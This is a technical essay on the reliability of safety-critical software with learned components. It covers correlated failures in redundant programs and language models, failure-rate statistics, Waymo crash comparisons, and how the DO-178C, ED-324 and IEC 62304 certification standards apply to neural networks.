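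## Whether redundancy and measured failure rates can be relied on

Tests cannot expose every fault, so engineers also need ways to deal with the faults that remain. Hardware engineers have long fitted spares in case a part fails, and measured how often parts fail so they know how far to trust them.

Suppose a pump's buzzer has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If a second buzzer fails independently, so that the failure of one makes the other no likelier to fail, the chance of losing both that year is

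1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

Adding a second copy of the alarm's software doesn't provide the same gain, because both copies have the same faults and fail at the same moment. Two copies of the 737 MAX's original MCAS, reading the same faulty sensor, would both have pushed the plane's nose down.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers can make redundant copies differ by having separate teams write programs for the same task. In N-version programming, several such programs run side by side and the system follows the majority. The Airbus A310's slat and flap controls used two programs and disconnected if the programs disagreed. Railway signals around Gothenburg also used two programs, and turned red if their results differed.

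Multi-version programming gives its full benefit only if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested version.

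The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 cases in a million. If they had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 cases, but this happened on 1,255.

| Versions failing on the same case | Number of cases |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 to 8 | 119 |

These counts also show what a vote would have been worth. Suppose a vote among three versions goes wrong whenever at least two of them fail. Averaged over every possible trio of the 27, the failures per million cases are:

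one version alone: about 700

vote of three, from the actual counts: about 37

vote of three, if failures were independent: about 1

Voting would have cut failures by a factor of 19, which is a worthwhile reduction, but an engineer who assumed that failures were independent would have expected a factor of more than 600.

The shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame either mistake on the specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

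The experiment tested short programs written for one problem, mostly by people with little professional experience, though the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers cannot calculate the method's benefit by multiplying the programs' failure rates, not that the method never works.

Cost used to limit N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions cheap, and that people are experimenting with many versions again. But if models write the versions, their mistakes may coincide too.

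### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice among wrong answers |
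| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Replacing weak models with strong ones reduces errors, but the errors that remain are more likely to match.

Knight and Leveson counted how often versions failed on the same case, whether or not their wrong outputs matched. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and measured how often the wrong answers matched. Both quantities matter to a voting system. When two of three models are wrong, they outvote the correct one if their answers match, but if their answers differ there is no majority and the system can stop safely.

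*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* provides a count closer to Knight and Leveson's. This 2024 paper found 160 questions, out of roughly 12,000, that all 37 of the models it examined got wrong. Even if each model had failed on 70% of the questions, independent failures would have produced almost no such cases:

12,000 × 0.7^37 ≈ 0.02

A few of the 160 may have a mistake in the answer key, which would make every model look wrong at once.

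A majority vote can even be less accurate than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer. Weaker models probably lowered the vote's accuracy, but shared mistakes also contributed, since the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

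Knowing how often pairs of models fail together is not enough to predict how a larger group will perform. Suppose three detectors each miss 10 of 100 pedestrians, and any two of them have 5 misses in common.

| Which misses the pairs share | Missed by all three | Missed by at least two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same 5 pedestrians for every pair | 5 | 5 |
| A different 5 for each pair | 0 | 15 |

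In the bottom row, a car that brakes when any detector finds a person would miss nobody, while a car that follows the majority would miss more people than a single detector does. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) makes the same point algebraically and proves that no rule for picking one model's answer can succeed when every model is wrong. Engineers have to test the three detectors together to know how well the combination works.

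### Cameras, radar and lidar

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, found that vision networks performing the same task tended, at least in some cases, to make errors on the same inputs. To imitate different sensors, they then used up to five two-dimensional views of three-dimensional digits. This reduced the overlap in errors, but not enough to cut the amount of test data needed by as much as independent errors would allow.

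Real sensors differ more than two views of a digit do, and *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues from physics that their errors should be nearly independent. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, which seldom cause camera errors. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects while lidar may report ones that aren't there. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls multiple types of sensor indispensable, though the company has an interest in defending its design.

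The argument from physics applies only to the sensors, and only to one condition at a time. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accepts it for cases such as sunlight blinding a camera while radar keeps measuring distance. It warns that redundancy can break down when sensors slip out of alignment, because each one still appears healthy, or when bad weather coincides with a worn sensor. Sensors also feed shared software. In Tempe, radar and lidar both detected Elaine Herzberg, but the program that used their data discarded her tracking history.

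Conventional software and learned models do not seem to differ in kind in whether their failures are independent. Separately written programs and separately trained models both fail together far more often than multiplying their individual failure rates would predict, and in both cases some inputs are probably harder than others. The measurements are too different to show which technology has the worse problem.

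Engineers can respond to shared failures differently in conventional software and in learned models. Knight and Leveson could trace a shared failure to a comparison of cosines, and a reviewer could then look for that mistake in any other version. If three learned detectors all miss the same pedestrian, the team has no such line of code to look for. It can vary the training data and the sensors, or add a conventional guard with a simpler task, and then has to test whether the failures still coincide.

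### Three divided by the failure rate

Engineers would not need to assume independence if they could measure how often the finished system fails. Suppose it fails at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, the failure-free run must be so long that a system with rate r would have had only a 5% chance of achieving it:

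e^(−rt) = 0.05

rt = ln 20 ≈ 3

t ≈ 3/r

If failures occur at a constant rate, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below r per hour takes about 3/r hours of testing without a failure. For a rate of one failure in 1,000 hours, that is 3,000 hours, or about four months. For the rate of one in a billion per hour that aviation engineers commonly require, it is 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need about 342 years, and a single failure during the test would raise the requirement from 3/r to about 4.7/r.

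Redundancy looks like a way out. If a car has three independent perception systems and goes wrong only when two fail in the same hour, each system can have a much higher failure rate, p:

3p² = 10^−9, so p ≈ 1.8 × 10^−5 per hour

3/p ≈ 164,000 hours

A hundred cars could drive that in about ten weeks. But if just 1% of a system's failures came from a cause it shared with another system, those failures alone would occur at about 180 times the target rate.

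Butler and Finelli (1993) showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that using redundant versions of a program does not avoid the need for excessive testing. Showing by experiment that two versions almost never fail together would require running them together for about as long as it would take to test the whole system. They concluded that reliability growth models, which predict the future failure rate from the pattern of bugs found and fixed so far, could not avoid excessive testing either.

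Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a failure-free run should lead someone to expect. If an assessor starts out regarding every failure rate as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure

chance of another s hours without failure = t / (t + s)

A year of operation without failure supports only even odds of another year without failure. An assessor needs strong beliefs from another source to promise far more than has been observed.

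### Evidence about the process

This arithmetic helps explain why standards for critical software concentrate on how carefully developers worked. DO-178C, as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, gives no guidance on models that predict reliability from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, does recommend statistical testing, but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

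Process evidence does not solve the problem. Reviews, traceability and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) give good reasons to expect few faults, but nobody has shown that following them produces a failure rate of one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini listed good engineering practice among the arguments that could not establish such a rate.

The gap matters more for learned components, because assessors can tell less about them from a record of careful work. They therefore need measured failure rates more, but demonstrating a rate of one in a billion would still take 342,000 years of testing.

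### What a fleet can measure

A less demanding target brings measurement within reach. In 2013, US roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher:

3 / (1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles

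At 25 mph, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 270 times as high as one in a billion per hour, so confirming it takes far less driving. Even so, a fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop would have needed 12.5 years to do it, and Google's cars had driven themselves only about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale.

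Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
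| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with federal regulators. The human figures come from police records for the same counties, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury figure to account for unreported crashes, assuming that police hear of only 68% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the human figure would be about 2.6, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. The comparison does not adjust for time of day and provides no evidence about driving in snow, which is rare in Waymo's cities.

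The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers. The researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, and they relied on Waymo for the mileage. Still, their injury figure is very close to Waymo's.

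Waymo's cars have now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock called for, but this does not establish how their rate of fatal crashes compares with that of human drivers. The 275 million figure assumes no deaths, and one death would raise it to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark also covers all US roads, including freeways. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. Its percentages imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58.

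These are failure rates for a whole service, including conventional software, several kinds of sensor and remote staff. They measure how often the service failed to prevent an injury, not how often a learned component was wrong. A service can also have a low crash rate despite recurring failures that seldom cause a crash, such as those behind Waymo's recalls involving school buses and closed lanes.

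### When the software changes

The 3/r rule assumes that r stays the same, but Waymo's 271.3 million miles span many software releases. A strict statistician could treat each release as a new system and restart the count of miles at zero.

How much this matters depends on how common the failure is. Suppose a release drives 30 million miles before the next one replaces it. At Waymo's average rate, it would have about 20 injury crashes, compared with about 113 at the human rate. That is enough data to show that the cars still injure people less often than human drivers do. A doubling to 40 would also be noticeable, but a rise from 20 to 24 could easily be chance. Deaths are much rarer. The human rate would produce an average of about a third of a death over that distance, so a release could be several times deadlier than human drivers without anyone noticing in time.

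Waymo defends combining data from different releases by arguing that smaller groups of miles give less certain estimates, and that researchers routinely combine different manufacturers' versions of automatic emergency braking. This is reasonable for estimating how the service has affected road safety so far. Waymo assesses the safety of each new release separately, by testing it against set criteria before deployment.

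Past failure rates would be a better guide to future ones if results stayed stable across releases. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its safety performance had held up while its operating area changed substantially. In Atlanta, for example, it had 86% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark after 5.4 million miles, and 87% fewer after 8.6 million. But the second figure includes the first 5.4 million miles, so the two were bound to be similar. Separate figures for each period would be a stronger test.

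Engineers can also carry over part of the old record and state how much they doubt the rest. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give a formal treatment of claims that an expert only partly believes. They were not writing about car updates, but similar reasoning applies. Suppose engineers are 95% confident that a new release is no worse than the old one, and have ruled out its being more than ten times worse. A cautious estimate of its injury crashes per million miles is then

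0.95 × 0.67 + 0.05 × 6.7 ≈ 0.97

This is still far below the human benchmark, so the count need not start at zero. The 95% figure is the weak point. Traceability can help support such a figure for a conventional update, but confidence in a retrained network has to come almost entirely from tests of the new version.

For very rare failures, the doubt takes over the calculation. If the old release had somehow achieved one failure in a billion hours, and the engineers thought there was a 5% chance that the new one failed once in 100,000 hours, their cautious estimate would be

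0.95 × 10^−9 + 0.05 × 10^−5 ≈ 5 × 10^−7 per hour

That is 500 times the target. To get back near one in a billion, they would have to reduce their doubt about the update from one in 20 to less than one in 10,000.

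## How far DO-178C reaches in aviation

DO-178C specifies the evidence regulators expect about how developers built and checked a civil aircraft's software. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* describes compliance with DO-178C's predecessor, DO-178B, as the main route to approval for about two decades. The current edition, published in December 2011, has the same purpose.

### Levels, objectives and requirements

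Engineers first work out how badly a software failure could affect the aircraft. This severity sets the software's level, which determines how many objectives its developers must meet. The counts below come from *DO-178C Guidance*, a web page by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Statements, branches and MC/DC |
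| B | Hazardous | 69 | Statements and branches |
| C | Major | 62 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

The largest increase is from Level D to Level C, which adds 36 objectives. Going from C to A adds only nine more, although at the higher levels someone other than the author must check more of the work.

Many of the objectives concern a chain of documents that runs from requirements to code. Suppose an aircraft needs a warning when pilots are about to land with the wheels up. A high-level requirement might be to sound a horn if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not locked down. Low-level requirements add the detail a programmer needs, such as which altitude sensor to read and how many low readings in a row should set off the horn. Programmers write source code from these, and a compiler turns it into the executable that runs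 on the aircraft. Reviewers check each stage against the one before.

Structural coverage comes last and becomes mandatory at level C. It can reveal missing tests, missing requirements and code that isn't based on any requirement.

### Which objectives a trained network can meet

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) examines how these objectives apply to a neural network that stops learning before release. It proposes treating training as part of the design of the whole system and giving the trained network to the software team as its low-level requirements. A programmer can write the code from the network's layers and weights alone, although weights are an unusual form of requirement. DO-331, a supplement to the standard, already lets developers use a design model, such as a control diagram,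 as low-level requirements.

DO-178C lets developers keep configuration values in a separate data file, and a neural network's weights could be stored there. But the developers would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, which is not practical for a large network.

The table below applies their analysis, and their later work on level C, to the main groups of objectives.

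| Group of objectives | Levels | For a trained network | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning, configuration management, quality assurance, dealings with the regulator | A to D | Met unchanged | They concern how people organise and record the work |
| Writing and reviewing high-level requirements | A to D | Met with reinterpretation | Training data counts as part of the requirements, so reviewers must check it too |
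| Testing against high-level requirements | A to D | Met with reinterpretation | The network passes if it is right often enough |
| Writing and checking low-level requirements | A to C | Met with reinterpretation | The trained network takes their place, and tests replace much of the review |
| Tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones | A to C | Without meaning | Nobody can tell which requirement a weight serves |
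| Reviewing source code | A to C | Met unchanged | The code is ordinary arithmetic that follows the network's layers |
| Testing against low-level requirements | A to C | Met with reinterpretation | Testers compare the installed code's outputs with the trained network's |
| Test coverage of low-level requirements | A to C | Without meaning | Nobody can list what the weights require |
| Structural coverage | A to C | Without meaning | One input can run all the code |

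Some of these markings are debatable. For example, developers can achieve full structural coverage of a network, although the example of the sensor alarm with one wrong weight showed that such coverage proves little.

Only three of the nine groups lose their meaning, but they are among the main ways an assessor would discover that software does something that is not in its requirements. None of the three applies at level D.

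### Runway signs at level D

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, tried the approach on a hypothetical system that reads airport signs through a camera while an aircraft taxis. A neural network finds each sign in the camera image, and ordinary text-recognition software reads it. In the level D version, the system only reads the sign aloud to a pilot, who can also see it.

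The network had to find at least 95% of signs, a figure the team chose arbitrarily. A flight simulator produced 500 images of four airports in varied weather and at different times of day, and the team added about 50 real images, mostly from cockpit videos on YouTube. Colleagues reviewed the training images against the written requirements, and the team sorted the test images into folders named after the requirement each one tested.

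At first the network did worse on the test images than the team wanted. Most failures came from too few training images of some condition, or from wrongly placed boxes around the signs. The team corrected these problems and retested until the network passed. It eventually found more than 99% of the signs in the simulated and real test images combined. This is a sensible way to find faults in data, but the final score may be too high if the team kept reusing the same test images.

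The real images are also too few to establish much. Even if the network had made no errors on 50 independent images, the rule for failure-free tests would put its error rate only below

3 / 50 = 6%

The requirement allowed 5%. The team was open about this, saying that it wanted to demonstrate the method and had not attempted exhaustive testing.

Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that a network can meet all the necessary level D objectives. This seems right, but it is weak evidence that DO-178C suits neural networks. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, source code review or structural coverage, so an assessor examines little of any program's internal workings, whether it is learned or conventional. That is acceptable because a failure would have only minor effects.

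### A second network for level C

A version of the sign reader that can brake the aircraft automatically would need level C. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype of this version with two networks of different designs. Different people developed the networks in different programming languages, using images from different flight simulators. A conventional program compares the two outputs and blocks them if they disagree about the type of sign or if the positions they give for it are too far apart.

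The team analysed 23 objectives that do not apply at level D, leaving out those it thought machine learning barely affected. It reports meeting 14 directly and another four by testing the network instead of the final code running on aircraft hardware. It cites the use of two networks and a monitor to justify the other five.

The detailed entries support that justification for only four objectives. Two concern the links between low-level and high-level requirements, and two concern test coverage. The fifth objective apparently concerns how parts of the software exchange data. The team says conventional methods could check this, but it left this out of the study.

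For those four objectives, the team argued that the second network would expose the first one's errors, instead of producing the evidence that DO-178C requires. That argument depends on how often both networks make the same mistake, because if both miss a sign, the monitor has no disagreement to detect. The experiments with separately written programs and separately trained models give good reason to expect shared mistakes. Dmitriev and colleagues measured how closely the networks' boxes overlapped, but they do not report how often both were wrong about the same sign.

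They also set the monitor to accept an overlap of only 0.32, so that the system would be available more than 95% of the time. SMIRK's developers, by comparison, required an overlap of 0.5 to count a box as correct.

This approach is even harder to use above level C. Levels B and A require stricter structural coverage, so the argument from two networks has to replace more evidence, and failures at those levels are more dangerous. If each network misread one sign in 100, both would still misread the same sign once in 10,000, even if their errors were independent. The team left the most critical version, for aircraft that taxi themselves, to future work.

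### ACAS Xu and its lookup table

The objections so far rest on the lack of a complete specification, but ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has one. Its designers calculated in advance what the aircraft should do in a very large number of situations and stored the results in a lookup table. Its inputs include the distance and direction of the other aircraft, both aircraft's speeds, and the previous advice. The output is one of five instructions: carry on, or turn left or right, either weakly or strongly.

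The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for many aircraft computers. *Reluplex* (2017) describes how engineers replaced it with 45 small networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network also accepts any value between the ones tested, so those tests cannot rule out a wrong answer.

A proof can cover the values in between. Suppose a toy network gives "carry on" a fixed score of 1, and scores "turn" from the distance d in kilometres:

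turn score = max(0, 4 − d)

An engineer wants to prove that the network advises a turn at every distance from 0 to 2 km. The proof has two cases. If 4 − d is zero or more, the turn score is 4 − d, which is at least 2 in this range and so is greater than 1. If 4 − d is negative, d is more than 4, which is outside the range. The network therefore advises a turn at every distance in the range, including those nobody tested.

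Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons that use the same "max" operation, which gives up to 2^300 cases. Reluplex, the proof program that gave the paper its name, avoids examining most of them. Its developers used it to check ten properties, such as whether a network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. The checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. The properties later became a standard test for proof tools. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) checked four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, 186 checks in all.

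Ten properties cover much less than the whole table, though. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) found that the networks it examined matched the table's advice in only 57% to 70% of situations that call for a manoeuvre. Some mismatches may be mild, such as a weak left turn instead of a strong one. Because the right advice in most situations is to carry on, a network can have high average accuracy and still do badly where a collision is possible.

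### A network that falls back on the table

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, kept the parts of the table that the networks get wrong. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible situations into boxes whose corners are entries in the table.
2. For each box, use proof tools to check every instruction the network could give anywhere inside it.
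3. If the tools cannot show that each of these matches the table's instruction for at least one corner, store that box's part of the table.
4. In flight, have a conventional program check whether the current situation is in a stored box. If it is, use the table, and otherwise use the network.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of guard, and here the guard has access to the right answer. Engineers can develop the switching program and the stored table under DO-178C in the usual way.

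To keep the proofs manageable, Damour and colleagues fixed the speed of both aircraft and considered only encounters at the same height. That left 304,000 boxes, compared with about 37 billion for the full range of situations.

A simpler version compares the network with the table at every entry, without the proofs. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for two simplified open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

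| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and stored entries together | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

The whole table serves as both training and test data because the network is meant to memorise it. In most machine learning, this overlap would be a serious mistake, because a network could pass the test by memorising the answers. Each combined system agrees with its table at every entry. It would do so even with a much worse network, because the developers would store more of the table. The quality of training therefore affects how much memory the system needs, but not whether it gives the specified answer.

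The guarantee applies only at the table's entries. In flight, the system rounds the actual situation to the nearest entry, whereas the original software interpolates between entries, so the two could give different advice near a boundary. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion entries for each network, and therefore considerably more memory.

Since the function has a full specification, engineers may not need a network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* uses a conventional data structure to compress the table instead. If the compressed table is small and fast enough, engineers could follow Salay and colleagues' suggestion to program fully specified functions conventionally.

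### What carries over to cameras

Pagetti (2022), who worked on the hybrid design, calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" because the right answers are available. A camera system has no table of right answers. The runway sign network processes pictures of 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the number of possible pictures has more than 118,000 digits. Nobody could store the right answer for each picture, and people might not agree on the right answer for many blurred or half-hidden signs.

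The fallback therefore does not work for vision, because there is no known correct answer for the program to switch to. Proofs carry over only partly, because they cover small changes to particular pictures but not sign recognition in general.

Partial references may still help check the network's output. Airports record where their signs are, so a conventional program could compare the network's reading with a map and the aircraft's position. This check could catch a misread sign at a known location, but it would not help with temporary signs or unmapped objects.

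### The standard in preparation

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first major publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, or ER-022 in Europe; 2021), compares existing standards with the way developers build learned components. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the publication concludes traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. The gaps include requirements that exist only in data, training data that may be incomplete, and unintended behaviour that ordinary testing is less likely to find.

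The committee's answer is a further standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, which would work alongside DO-178C. It introduces the "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more trained models together with the data processing they need. Developers would take it through an added life cycle:

1. Write requirements for the constituent, derived from those of the whole system.
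2. Collect and prepare data, check its quality, and divide it into training, validation and test sets.
3. Design and train the model.
4. Check that the requirements were right and that the data and the trained model meet them.
5. Turn the model into software or hardware under DO-178C or its hardware counterpart, DO-254.

The standards used in the last step do not change. Developers must also show that the model performs as well on the aircraft's computer as it did after training, because converting it to run on different hardware can change its outputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers can confirm this only once the model is part of a larger system.

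SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, limit the standard's first issue to models that learn from labelled examples before release, and to level C or below. One slide equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and the acceptance of some errors. It also describes a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. That sounds like the view that learned components fail as other software does, but a "correct" model can still give wrong answers as long as it meets the thresholds.

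The standard, ED-324, is late. EUROCAE once aimed to publish it by the end of 2025. A first ballot that closed in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and the August slides gave June 2026 as the target. In late October 2026, the EUROCAE committee's web page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

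### What regulators accept meanwhile

EASA, the European regulator, began by writing general guidance. In its current concept paper, from 2024, it asks for "learning assurance", meaning systematic steps to find and correct errors in the training process and to show that the result performs well enough on new data. One objective is a numerical bound on how much worse the network may do on new data than on its training data. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA concedes in the guidance that the bounds available from theory are usually too loose for large networks.

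EASA initially accepts learned components only at level C or lower. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that it also does not let developers lower a component's level simply because the component is part of a larger system. That could be a problem for the level C sign reader, whose developers assigned each of its two networks to level D, reasoning that the monitor would catch the networks' errors.

A new version of the guidance, Proposed Issue 03, was still open for consultation when Christensen and colleagues wrote in 2026. It extends the scope from machine learning to AI in general. EASA is also preparing formal rules under RMT.0742, a task the EU's AI Act requires. It has worried that ED-324 may arrive too late to support those rules.

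The FAA, its American counterpart, started with individual projects. Developers propose how a particular learned component could comply with existing rules, and the agency records what it accepts in an "issue paper". The first approvals are for models that do not change during use.

In an early case, a Collins Aerospace function uses a small network instead of a slower conventional algorithm to recommend a cruising altitude. The FAA approved an issue paper on how the function can comply at level D, based on evidence about its operating conditions, training data and test results. Cofer, one of the three engineers who describe the case, works for Collins. The case is easy in that the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the original algorithm can provide answers to compare with the network's, much as the table does for ACAS Xu.

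The FAA has also objected that ED-324 focuses on how developers build a model and gives too little attention to the model they deploy. It wants requirements for measurable properties of the finished network, such as its expected error and how much small changes in the input change its output. The 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds support this objection, since their development records would have been identical. The disagreement is partly about emphasis, since ED-324's draft life cycle also requires tests of the trained model. But until the regulators settle it, a developer seeking approval in both the United States and Europe may have to prepare two sets of evidence.

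## How far IEC 62304 reaches in medical devices

A neural network conflicts less obviously with IEC 62304 than with DO-178C, mainly because IEC 62304 requires less. It lists the steps that makers of medical software must carry out and document, but it lets them choose most of the methods and sets no measure of structural coverage. The current text dates from 2006, with an amendment from 2015. According to the summary by IEC (2015), the standard does not cover validation or final release of a device, even one that consists entirely of software.

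### Three safety classes

Manufacturers assign software to a class according to the worst harm a failure could cause. The table, based on a summary by MathWorks, which sells engineering software, shows some of the development steps each class adds.

| Class | Worst harm | Steps added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | No injury | Planning, requirements |
| B | Non-serious injury | Architecture, verification of each unit, integration testing |
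| C | Death or serious injury | Detailed design of each unit |

When manufacturers choose a safety class, they must assume that the software will fail. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, quotes the rule that the probability of failure "shall be assumed to be 1" and complains that manufacturers often wrongly apply it beyond classification. The rule suits neural networks well because their developers already expect them to be wrong on some inputs.

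Hospitals that write their own software can also use the standard. *First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304* (Höss, Lampe and colleagues, 2014) describes a program used at a Heidelberg cancer centre that treats patients with particle beams. After maintenance, the program compares the old and new settings of 177 control units and recommends which beam checks to repeat. In the worst case, it would report that no checks were needed when the beam was wrong. The team took 240 person-days to put 38 risk controls in place, and ran 63 system tests.

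Höss and colleagues describe traceability from requirements to system tests as a central demand of the standard. A team can provide this traceability for a neural network because it does not involve the network's weights.

### A tumour detector, clause by clause

Suppose a company trains a network to mark possible tumours in mammograms (breast X-rays). A missed cancer can kill, so the company puts the network in class C.

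| Clause | Subject | What happens with the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.1 | Planning | The company adds data collection and training to the plan |
| 5.2 | Requirements | It states how many tumours the network must find, and at what false-alarm rate |
| 5.3 | Architecture | It separates the network from the software that displays the pictures |
| 5.4 | Detailed design | It can file the layers and weights, but reviewers learn little from them |
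| 5.5 | Unit verification | It measures errors on new pictures, against a target it chose |
| 5.6, 5.7 | Integration and system testing | It tests the whole product much as usual |
| 6, 8 | Maintenance and change control | It records each version, but cannot tell which outputs retraining will affect |
| 7 | Risk management | It adds causes such as gaps in the training data |
| 9 | Problem resolution | It investigates missed tumours, but may not find a cause |

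Clause 5.4.2, as quoted by the testing-tool company LDRA (2023), requires "enough detail to allow correct implementation" of each software unit. A unit is a part that the maker chooses not to divide further, so it can call the whole network one unit. The network's layers and weights give a programmer enough detail to implement it exactly.

That arguably satisfies the wording, but it defeats much of the purpose, because a reviewer cannot spot a mistake in the weights as they could in the design of a pump alarm. But the clause is also awkward for conventional software. The Johner Institute asks what the "design" of a unit could be if the maker does not divide the unit any further.

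Unit verification is similarly permissive. The standard lists some acceptance criteria, such as whether variables start with the right values, and the code that runs a network could easily meet them. The company can add a more useful criterion, such as finding 85% of the tumours in 2,000 new mammograms, but the standard sets neither number. An assessor who thinks 85% is too low has to argue from the risk to patients, because the company has completed the verification step.

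An assessor applying DO-178C would at least notice that some required evidence was missing or meaningless, but the tumour detector's file could look complete under IEC 62304.

### Treating a pretrained model as unknown software

The standard has special rules for software of unknown provenance (SOUP), which is existing third-party software not developed for use in a medical device. The Heidelberg program relied on two such products, Windows Server 2008 and a library for reading data files. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) notes that public machine-learning libraries also count as SOUP when a device uses them to run a model. Makers must separately validate the tools they use to label data and train models.

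*Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues, 2021) proposes treating trained models from third parties in the same way. The table below applies the main duties it lists to a file-reading library and a pretrained tumour detector.

| Duty | File-reading library | Pretrained tumour detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specify its function and performance | Read every valid settings file correctly | Find a stated share of tumours |
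| Specify the hardware and software it needs | Operating system and memory | Processor and machine-learning library |
| Plan how to integrate and test it | Use files with known contents | Use mammograms with known diagnoses |
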